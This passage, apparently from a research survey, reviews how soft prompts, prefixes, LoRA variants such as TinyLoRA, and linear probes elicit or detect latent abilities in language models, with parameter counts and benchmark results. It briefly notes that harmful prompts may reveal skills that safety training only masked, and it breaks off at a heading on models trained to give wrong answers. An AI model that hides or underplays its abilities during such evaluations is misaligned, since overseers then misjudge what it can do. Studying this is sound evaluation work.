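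The last experiment tested prefixes on two tasks that a deeper model, trained on the same mixture, had never seen. A prefix of length ten reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, which combines two familiar skills, but only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it appears. In a four-layer model, a LoRA update reached 92% on this second task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0%, so the task isn't especially hard and the prefix didn't fail for lack of trained parameters.

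Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but can't teach entirely new ones. If they are right, a text prompt that gets a model to behave harmfully shows that safety training masked a skill without removing it.

The derivation is sound, but it covers a single attention layer with fixed inputs. In a deeper model, the prefix in the first layer changes what the second layer receives. Petrov and colleagues analyzed this effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. The second layer's scores gain a term that depends on token $j$, so the prefix can change which of two tokens gets more attention. The prefix can rescale the part of the score in which tokens $i$ and $j$ interact, but can't otherwise change it. This restriction is much weaker than being unable to change what the model attends to. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and Petrov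 and colleagues say they don't know how far their results apply to large models.

### Putting the answers in the prompt

A prefix can also contain the answers. Petrov and colleagues describe a transformer built so that a single soft-prompt vector can produce any mapping from one input token to one output token. The vector lists the answer for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the entry for its input. They consider this unrealistic because pretraining does not prepare a model to use its prompt as a lookup table.

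Later papers proved much stronger results. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

These results show that a suitable transformer exists, but its weights may look nothing like those that pretraining produces, so the results need not contradict the sorting experiment. An evaluator needs to know what prompts can do to a particular model. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that a strong enough transformer can approximate any function in a broad class when given the right prompt. They also constructed, for a given single transformer layer,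 datasets that no prompt of any length could make it memorise.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They took a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights, and proved that some soft prompt almost surely makes it approximate any reasonably smooth function. Their method uses a classical way of estimating a function from $n$ known points, which averages the known answers and gives nearby points more weight:

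$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \exp\!\left(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\right) y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n \exp\!\left(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\right)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer at point $x_i$, and $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The formula has the same form as attention. For each point, Hsu and Lai solve a small set of linear equations to find a prompt vector. The vector's score against the input matches the exponent, up to terms that cancel, and its value is $y_i$. They also raise all the prompt's scores by a constant so that the input's attention to itself becomes negligible.

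All the information about the function is in the prompt, not in the random network. The proof is also consistent with the attention argument. The input is a single token, so there is no relative attention among input tokens to change. With many prompt vectors, unlike with a prefix of length one, the input can determine which of them the model attends to.

Storing a function this way takes many more vectors as inputs grow more complicated. If the input varies in $d$ independent ways and the function changes at a bounded rate, the guaranteed squared error with $n$ vectors falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving this error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors when $d = 1$ and 64 times as many when $d = 10$. The vectors also have to grow larger as $n$ increases.

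Genewein and colleagues found something similar by ordinary training. With a trained soft prompt of six vectors, a tiny untrained transformer made nearly optimal predictions of flips from coins of random bias, which requires estimating the bias from the flips so far. The predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips, the length of the training sequences. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older type of network, so the result depends on the transformer's structure.

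Genewein and colleagues also found a limit to soft prompts in transformers that had already learned to predict coins of every bias. A soft prompt could specialise such a model to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and its predictions remained good up to 200 flips. But a soft prompt could not make the model predict optimally when each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%. Increasing the prompt from six vectors to 25 didn't solve this, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning did. They explain that a prompt works like evidence about which coin is in use. More evidence generally concentrates the model's probability on a single bias and can't leave it split between exactly two.

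Success with a prefix therefore doesn't prove latent ability, but it can be good evidence for it. A single vector that unlocks a wide range of correct answers in a large pretrained model is hard to explain as a stored table of answers. A 100-vector prompt for T5's largest model is less convincing by itself, since it has 409,600 numbers and one of the SuperGLUE tasks has only 250 training examples. Testing on longer or unfamiliar inputs helps, as the untrained coin predictor shows.

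Another useful check would be whether the model reads different parts of the prefix for different inputs, as a lookup table requires. In the prefixes Petrov and colleagues examined, the model distributed its attention across the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. This favours selection over lookup. Real language tasks are also probably too varied for a short prompt to store. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, prefixes on an untrained GPT-2 barely beat always guessing the most common answer.

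The opposite inference is less reliable. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if a prefix fails, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. But the coin predictor had learned both coins, and still no prompt could make it predict a mixture of them.

### When training fails

T5's original pretraining taught the models to fill gaps in text, with special marker tokens in every input and at the start of every answer. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for these models, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks the mid-sized models never learned to give a valid answer and scored zero, often because they copied part of the question or wrote nothing.

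Full fine-tuning of the same models worked, so the zero scores reflected an output habit that the prompt couldn't override. Lester and colleagues fixed this by training the models for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation, about 10% as many steps as the original pretraining. An evaluator who tried only soft prompts on the original models would have wrongly concluded that they had no latent ability on those tasks.

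Starting values can also decide the result. Lester and colleagues compared starting from random numbers, embeddings of common words and embeddings of the possible answers. The answers worked best, but the large differences seen in small models disappeared in the largest. Li and Liang found that with few training examples, prefixes gave poor and erratic results when they started from random numbers. Starting from the model's activations for real words helped a great deal, even with irrelevant words such as "elephant". An evaluator should therefore try several starting points at each length before recording a failure.

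More vectors don't always help. In Li and Liang's tests, scores peaked at a prefix length of about 10 for describing tables and about 200 for summarising. Longer prefixes lowered the training loss but did slightly worse on test examples, which suggests overfitting. The longest prefix therefore doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of what the method can do.

A prefix's parameter count also depends on whether it includes parameters used only during training. Li and Liang found that training the keys and values directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate, so they instead trained a smaller matrix together with a feed-forward network that expanded it into the prefix. After training, they kept only the prefix. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) attributes much of the benefit of this method to structure that the network makes the keys and values share.

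The temporary network can be far larger than the prefix. If its last layer expanded 512 numbers into the 65,536 of one Llama-3-8B prefix position, that layer alone would have about 34 million weights. The size of the final prefix is the right upper bound on how many numbers are enough to unlock an ability, because anyone who had those numbers could insert them directly. But it understates how many parameters were trained to find them, so an evaluator should report both counts.

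Reading a trained soft prompt reveals little about how it works. Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens closest to each trained vector and found sensible clusters, such as different forms of the word "technology". Possible answers to the task often appeared among these neighbours, and prompts trained on a question set with many science questions had neighbours such as "science" and "engineering". But the tokens made little sense when read in sequence. Several vectors in the longer prompts also had the same neighbours, which may mean the prompts had more capacity than they needed.

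## Training a small change to the weights: adapters, LoRA rank sweeps and smaller updates

Soft prompts and prefixes affect a model's feed-forward layers only indirectly, through attention. An evaluator can change those layers directly by inserting small trainable modules into the frozen model or by training a small correction to the weights. Corrections to the weights are more useful for counting parameters because recent versions can have as few as one trainable parameter.

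*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) introduced the inserted module, called a bottleneck adapter. It takes the $d$ numbers that represent one position in the text, $h$, and compresses them to $m$ numbers. It then applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, expands the result back to $d$ numbers and adds it to the original:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h).$$

Because the adapter's output is added to its input, an adapter with weights close to zero barely affects the model, so training starts from roughly the original behaviour. The bottleneck width $m$ sets the adapter's size. In Llama-3-8B, where $d$ is 4,096, the narrowest adapter ($m = 1$) has 8,192 weights, leaving aside a few bias terms. Two adapters in each of the 32 layers, as in the original design, have 524,288 weights in total. The original method also retrained the final classification layer and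 the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the activations, so a fair count has to include them.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which dates from 2021, leaves the network's structure alone. Suppose a frozen matrix $W$ turns $k$ input numbers into $d$ output numbers. LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. $A$ reads $r$ numbers from the input, and $B$ turns them into a change in the output. The shared width $r$ is the rank. At rank 1 the update can push the output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

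Each matrix then needs $r(d+k)$ trained numbers instead of $dk$. According to the LoRA survey by Li and colleagues, training 37.7 million numbers, about 0.02% of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, matched or slightly exceeded full fine-tuning at turning questions into database queries and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Why a rank sweep starts in the millions

Each layer of a Llama model has seven matrices to which researchers usually apply LoRA. Four belong to attention (query, key, value and output) and three to the feed-forward layer (gate, up and down). In Llama-3-8B, the input and output widths add up to 8,192 for the query and output matrices, 5,120 for the key and value matrices, and 18,432 for each feed-forward matrix. At rank 1, LoRA therefore trains

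$$32 \times (2 \times 8{,}192 + 2 \times 5{,}120 + 3 \times 18{,}432) = 2{,}621{,}440$$

numbers. The rank has to be a whole number, so the next possible size is 5.2 million. If 13 numbers were enough to bring out an ability, every rank would probably succeed, and the sweep would show only that 2.6 million are enough.

Adapting fewer matrices lowers the minimum size of the update. A rank-1 update to a single key matrix has 5,120 parameters. But the result then depends heavily on which matrices the evaluator picks. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an attention-only update of 250 million parameters did worse than a feed-forward-only update of 240 million.

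Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, found a way to keep all the matrices and still train far fewer numbers. Their method relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. LoRA-XS takes the $r$ strongest pieces of each pretrained matrix, freezes them and trains only a small square matrix $R$ that recombines them:

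$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top.$$

Here $V$ holds the input directions, $U$ the output directions and $\Sigma$ the strengths. $R$ has $r^2$ entries however wide the model is, so rank 1 on the 224 matrices of Llama-3-8B takes 224 numbers. At this rank, each number only scales the strongest component of one matrix up or down.

Bałazy and colleagues argue that the best directions would be the strongest ones in the average weight change that fine-tuning requires. That change isn't known in advance, so they use the strongest directions of the pretrained weights instead. Because pretrained weights are roughly the accumulated changes from pretraining, these directions should work well when the new task resembles pretraining. In their tests, they beat random directions on several language tasks but made little difference on a sentiment task, which the researchers suggest has less in common with language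 modelling.

The method also suits parameter counting because its directions come from the pretrained weights alone. Like random directions, they are chosen without using a solution to the task, so a low count is still informative.

TinyLoRA, which Morris and colleagues introduced, removes the last limit. It keeps the LoRA-XS formula but builds $R$ as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$:

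$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

Only the $u$ coefficients $v_i$ are trainable, and many matrices can share them. If all 224 matrices share one coefficient, training adjusts a single number, which scales a different random change to each matrix. TinyLoRA therefore resembles the random projection used in the intrinsic-dimension studies, but it changes each matrix only along that matrix's strongest directions.

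| Method on Llama-3-8B | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoRA | 2,621,440 | 20,971,520 | 167,772,160 |
| LoRA-XS | 224 | 14,336 | 917,504 |
| TinyLoRA | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |

The rank affects TinyLoRA's results even though it doesn't change the number of trained parameters. In Morris and colleagues' tests on 3-billion-parameter models, keeping two directions from each matrix (rank 2) worked slightly better than keeping one, and keeping more made the results worse. They suspect that the extra directions make it harder to find good values for so few coefficients. For a fixed number of coefficients, giving each matrix one of its own worked better than having many matrices share several. When sharing was necessary, it worked better among matrices at a similar depth in the network than among matrices of the same type.

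### Results with 13 parameters

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In the RL version, the model wrote four answers to each problem in each of three passes through the data, with a reward for an exact match:

| Trained parameters | RL | SFT |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 probably comes from the sharing. The model has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total, and dividing them into groups of up to 16 takes 13 groups.

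Training a single parameter with RL still raised the score by about 4 points. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, scored about 82% with one trained parameter and 94.7% with 13. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL does to reach the same score.

They suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and that training changed only its style. For example, the update may have made it write longer answers, which helps in maths and may take few parameters. During training on harder problems, the larger updates produced longer answers and higher rewards.

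The size of the update supports this view. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, far too few to store the answers to 1,319 test problems or a course in arithmetic, so the knowledge the model used to solve them must already have been in its weights. Given the doubts about the 76% baseline, part of the gain may just be better answer formatting. That would also be elicitation, but of a less interesting ability than mathematics.

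Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested whether RL makes good use of so few numbers. They compared it with Bayesian optimisation, which tries out settings, fits a statistical model of how the score depends on them and uses it to choose what to try next. This is impractical for millions of parameters but works well for a handful. For each comparison, both methods searched the same random directions in Qwen2.5-7B, with these average gains on MATH-500:

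| Trained numbers | RL | Bayesian optimisation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 6.9 points | 10.3 points |

With two trainable parameters, RL scored almost 5 points below what was achievable in the space it was searching. This is direct evidence that a failed training run with very few parameters doesn't prove there were too few. Bayesian optimisation's advantage disappeared in this model at eight parameters, and with 64 or 256 it generally did worse than RL.

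TinyLoRA did less well in the same experiments than in the original paper. Training 256 parameters with RL raised the MATH-500 score by 16.9 points, about 59% of the 28.5-point gain from a rank-32 LoRA with 81 million parameters, whereas Morris and colleagues reported recovering 87% with 196 parameters. The two groups used different benchmarks, answer sampling and ways of sharing coefficients, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They do show that whether a few hundred parameters are nearly enough depends on the set-up, even within one family of models.

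### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters

According to Morris and colleagues, RL has an advantage partly because a reward carries at most one bit of information, while SFT uses up much of a small update's capacity on the incidental wording of the examples. They also argue that RL separates useful features from useless ones. Features that don't affect correctness appear about equally often in good and bad answers, so their influence cancels out over many samples, while the influence of useful features accumulates.

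The argument about separating features is more convincing. The GSM8K run produced up to 90,000 rewards, which could carry up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what 13 numbers can hold. So the small amount of information in the rewards can't by itself explain why 13 numbers are enough.

On-policy distillation is a better test because it gives the model a lot of information about its own answers. A student model writes answers, and a stronger teacher model supplies a training signal for every token. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher by RL and then distilled it into a TinyLoRA student. On maths problems, the student earned about 10% more reward than a TinyLoRA model trained directly by RL for the same number of steps.

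SFT's handicap probably comes from imitating text that the model would not have written itself. If detailed signals were the problem, distillation should have done worse than it did. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs, but they didn't test this. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would be easy to add to any parameter sweep and would separate the effect of the training method from that of the text.

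Morris and colleagues say the main limit of their results is that they cover only maths. Zhu and colleagues tested maths, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries, and their compressed students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. This is a share of the final score, which is a more lenient measure than a share of the gap, but the result makes it less likely that tiny updates work only on maths problems. Neither group tested open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

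### Model size and model family

Larger models seem to need fewer trained parameters. Morris and colleagues found this across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, and they suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful for many tasks. Because their 95% target favours models that start close to the ceiling, the share of the gap recovered is a fairer measure. Their six-benchmark averages give these figures for two models labelled Instruct and one specialised in maths:

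| Approximate number trained | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 29% | 66% | – |
| 55 | 47% | 62% | – |
| 200 | 80% | 87% | 29% |
| 400 | 88% | 95% | 70% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 96% | 80% |

The trend holds in the first two columns, although the baselines are uncertain and there are only two model sizes. Morris and colleagues mention that larger models often have more matrices to adapt, which might itself help. That can't explain the trend here, since the 3B model has more adapted matrices (252) than the 7B model (196).

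Training about 200 parameters recovered only 29% of the maths model's gap, which is surprising because a model with more mathematical training might be expected to need a smaller update. Its gap was also larger, at 22.3 points compared with 14.9 for the ordinary 7B model. The maths model probably had more ability to bring out, and doing so may take more parameters. A higher parameter count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has less latent ability.

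*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a sharper effect of size with SFT. The training examples were reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, the long worked solutions that the model writes before its final answer. Training on just 29 of these traces restored substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting unseen traces.

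The 32B model also improved substantially with a rank-1 LoRA, which had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model had in total. According to the paper, this is evidence that the larger model didn't succeed merely because it had more parameters to train, and that general reasoning may already be partly latent in large models.

The results for the smaller models are harder to interpret. RL on 13 parameters improved a 7B model from the same family, though on easier problems, so the failure of training on 29 traces doesn't show that the 7B model had no latent reasoning ability. DeepSeek R1 is far larger, and its solutions may rely on steps that a 7B model can imitate but not carry out reliably. The falling prediction error fits this explanation, and is also a reason not to use loss in place of a test score to judge whether training has brought out an ability.

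The number of trained parameters needed also differs between models of similar size from different developers. Morris and colleagues report that Qwen models need roughly a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, the 3B Qwen model scored 74% on GSM8K and the 3B Llama model scored 60%. An 8B Llama model reached 85% with about 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found that updates this small produced only small gains in Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

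The difference may come from architecture or pretraining. Qwen's developers included data meant to improve maths performance, and Morris and colleagues note that the models may have seen problems similar to those in GSM8K. If so, the low count could partly measure how easily training brings back remembered solutions. Thinking Machines Lab chose Llama for its main RL experiments because Qwen's pretraining makes it harder to tell what RL adds.

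### What happens at rank 1 and above

Thinking Machines Lab compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On GSM8K and a harder set of maths problems, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning to within the noise. When they trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, the learning curves were almost identical at the ranks they tried.

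They had expected this from counting the rewards. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gives at most 320,000 bits of information, while rank-1 LoRA has well over two million parameters to store them in. Performance may therefore stay flat across an entire RL rank sweep, and an evaluator would need LoRA-XS or TinyLoRA to see where it starts to fall.

The search over learning rates mattered because the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. An evaluator who reused the learning rate from full fine-tuning would probably find that small updates underperform and wrongly blame their size.

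SFT can also work at rank 1 when the dataset is small. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 DeepSeek R1 traces and compared the result with full fine-tuning on the same data:

| Test | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
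| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest of these recoveries, on AIME 2024, is also the least certain because that benchmark has only 30 problems. The rank-1 and full versions differ by three problems there and by six on MATH500.

Rank 1 also makes it easier for an evaluator to see what training changed. The matrix $A$ then produces only one number from its input at each token, so Ward and colleagues could record the text on which each of the 448 updates was most active. Some were most active on mathematical symbols, others on words such as "Wait" that mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The model still did better than before training when they switched off all the attention updates, but switching off the feed-forward updates hurt its performance badly and left it below its original score on one test. This agrees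 with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that the feed-forward layers are the important ones to train.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, asked how small an update could reproduce the effects of earlier RL training. For each of four pairs of models, an original and its RL-trained version, they trained a rank-32 LoRA on the original to match the RL-trained model's token probabilities. Each LoRA changed only the attention matrices and was trained on 100 randomly chosen problems. In all four pairs, the adapted model matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

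Akgül and colleagues' updates had between 0.27% and 0.49% as many numbers as the models had parameters. For a 7B model, that is about 20 million numbers, so the experiment gives a much weaker upper bound than TinyLoRA does. The 100 problems also understate the data needed to find the solution, because the RL-trained model had already learned from many more.

Their comparison of the outputs is better evidence of elicitation. Given the same preceding text, the original and RL-trained models ranked different tokens first at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL-trained model's top token was nearly always among the original's top five and ranked about second on average. The original model's prediction was uncertain at most of these positions.

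Akgül and colleagues also replaced the original model's token with the RL-trained model's preferred one wherever the two disagreed, and the original then matched the RL-trained model's score exactly. They take this as proof that the few changed tokens cause the whole improvement, but the match is almost automatic. Both models always chose their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement essentially makes the original write out the other model's answer. The informative result is how few corrections were needed.

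### When low rank falls short

In Thinking Machines Lab's SFT experiments, low-rank updates at first learned as quickly as full fine-tuning. They fell behind after a certain number of steps, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning, but less from each further example. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the update running out of capacity for what the dataset contains.

A rough calculation shows when to expect this. Earlier research on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and each token of the text used to train language models typically carries about 1 bit of information that the model couldn't predict. At these rates, a rank-1 update to Llama-3-8B could memorise about 5 million tokens. This estimate is probably pessimistic, since a model can benefit from a text without memorising it.

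Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested LoRA far beyond that limit. They trained models on programming and maths, using either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. At the usual ranks, models trained with LoRA learned less than fully fine-tuned ones but kept more of their earlier abilities. By the rough calculation above, memorising 20 billion tokens would take 10 billion parameters, more than Llama-3-8B has in total.

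The likely reason is that an update has to store any new knowledge, but needs to store little to bring out a latent ability. Each of a thousand unrelated facts adds to the size of the smallest possible update, while getting a model to check its work more often may take one adjustment that helps on every problem. If a model needs millions of trained parameters to answer questions about an unfamiliar subject, and its score keeps rising with the LoRA rank, it is probably learning the subject.

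This inference is uncertain in both directions. A small update can't add much knowledge, but it can add a little, and that may be enough if the model lacked only one fact or one step. A rank-1 update can also be large enough to teach more than its name suggests. Ward and colleagues' training set had about 10 million tokens and their update had nearly 10 million numbers, so by the same rough calculation the update could have stored the entire set. Their case for elicitation therefore depends on how well the model did on new problems, whereas an update of 13 parameters is so small that its size is itself evidence for elicitation.

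Low-rank training can fall behind full fine-tuning for reasons other than having too few parameters. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning traces, and no version of LoRA at rank 64 or 256 surpassed full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the task, which demands a lot of capacity. But increasing the constant that multiplies $BA$ brought LoRA closer to full fine-tuning without adding any parameters, so part of the shortfall came from how the update was trained.

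The same problem affects one of the few results that seem to contradict Thinking Machines Lab's. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used RL on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at ranks 8, 64 and 256, and concluded that rank 8 is too small to learn reasoning. At rank 256, DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already had RL training, improved from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. Each run was limited to 24 hours on a single GPU, which may allow fewer than 300 updates.

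Rank 8 could easily hold the information in the rewards, since 7,000 problems with eight answers each provide at most 56,000 bits per pass. Khan and colleagues also found that the higher-rank updates moved the models up to three times as far from their starting behaviour, so the rank-8 updates were probably too slow for a 24-hour run. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have given the same gains as a higher rank. Moving further sometimes hurt performance, though, as a maths-specialised model's score on MATH500 collapsed at rank 256 but mostly stayed the same at lower ranks.

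## Reading and editing activations: linear probes and steering

Prefixes, adapters and LoRA change what a model writes. An evaluator can instead examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a question. If the evaluator can use a simple formula to extract the right answer from the activations when the written answer is wrong, the model may have an ability that doesn't appear in its writing.

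The usual formula is a linear probe. Training one takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on questions with known yes-or-no answers.
2. Record the activations $h$ after one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the question.
3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn $h$ into a probability of "yes".
4. Test the probe on new questions, then repeat the process for the other layers.

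The probability is

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activations at each position, so a yes-or-no probe has 4,096 weights $w$ and one constant $b$, or 4,097 trained numbers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) rescales each activation by its mean and spread before applying the weights. This doesn't add to the count, because the rescaling can be included in $w$ and $b$. A probe that chooses among several answers needs a set of weights for each answer.

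### What a successful probe proves

A successful probe supports the claim that information is present in the model's activations. People also conclude from it that the model uses the information to produce its answers, and that the model could act on the information after some small change. The probe supports neither of these conclusions, because researchers train it outside the model, and that training doesn't test whether the model's later layers respond to the same pattern.

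To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) did this for models that can call an outside tool. A linear probe could predict from the activations whether a model would call the tool, and editing the activations could reverse the decision.

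A model often fails to act on information that a probe can read from its activations. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a medical hazard. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time (its AUROC). The researchers then tried to correct the model by pushing its activations towards those of the hazards it had caught. The best setting made the model flag 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

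Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour, but they get this figure by subtracting a detection rate from a measure of ranking. The probe may also have had an easy cue in the source of each case. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half came from real patient messages. The doctor's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a probe that only recognised which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%.

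In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) compared probes and models more fairly by scoring both on the same questions with the same measure. They gave eight models engineering sketches written as text and asked which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes. Probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on macro-F1, an average of accuracy-like scores for the eight relations. The models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344.

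A model that always gives the same label would score exactly 0.028 on this test, so at least the worst result may reflect a strong preference for one answer word rather than trouble using geometry. Fine-tuning three of the models with LoRA on only 400 labelled pairs improved their answers substantially, as one would expect if they already had the ability and needed little training to show it.

The probes' success is also less impressive than it looks, because the information needed to answer was already in the question and the activations preserved it. Probes on copies of the models with random weights scored only about 0.2 lower, far above the chance level of 0.125. A conventional machine-learning method given only the shapes' coordinates scored about 0.70.

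This problem applies to any claim that a model's activations contain particular information. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out that, under a weak assumption, the activations contain as much information about a linguistic task as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could then extract anything that the sentence determines. It is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the information, which again requires some measure of the probe's size.

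### Whether the probe learned the task itself

With thousands of trained numbers, even a linear probe can memorise a good deal. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The activations have no reason to encode these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

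| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels but far better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Random labels aren't a perfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to this control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike a natural language task. *Probing via Prompting* used a trained prefix as the probe, which reached 74.48% on random labels. That score would make the prefix an unselective probe, but prefixes barely worked on an untrained model. The pretrained model probably helped to learn the random labels, so the control score didn't measure the probe alone.

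A control works best when it preserves the shortcut the researchers are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from different points in a model's written reasoning. Position alone partly predicted the labels, so one control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B. The equivalent for the medical cases would be to shuffle the hazard labels separately within the doctor's cases and within the real messages.

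Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. Suppose that one person wants to send all the labels to another who already has the activations. The sender can transmit a probe, followed by whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The total length is

$$L = L(\text{probe}) - \sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i),$$

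where $y_i$ is the label for activations $h_i$. A probe that memorises may predict the labels well, but it is expensive to send.

On the first layer of ELMo, the standard probe was 97.5% accurate on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, a modest difference, but the description length was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. The method also removes parts of the probe that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. The layer widths that Voita and Titov report imply that a probe that began with about 2 million weights kept roughly 40,000 for the real labels and 307,000 for the random ones. They got similar description lengths from prequential coding, which sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe.

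Pimentel and colleagues argue for comparing many probes instead of choosing one. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep the probes that no other beats on both. They measure complexity in several ways, including the rank of the probe's weight matrix and how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels. The area under the curve, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, is larger when simple probes can make accurate predictions from the activations. When the task was to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

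Their curve is essentially a parameter sweep for probes, and it shows that a low parameter count can mean that the task was easy, not that the model had learned anything relevant to it. The same problem applies to sweeps of trained updates. On simple tasks such as labelling parts of speech, the smallest probes did best with codes that only identified each word. Looking up each word's usual label was already 86% accurate in English.

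### Models trained to give wrong answers

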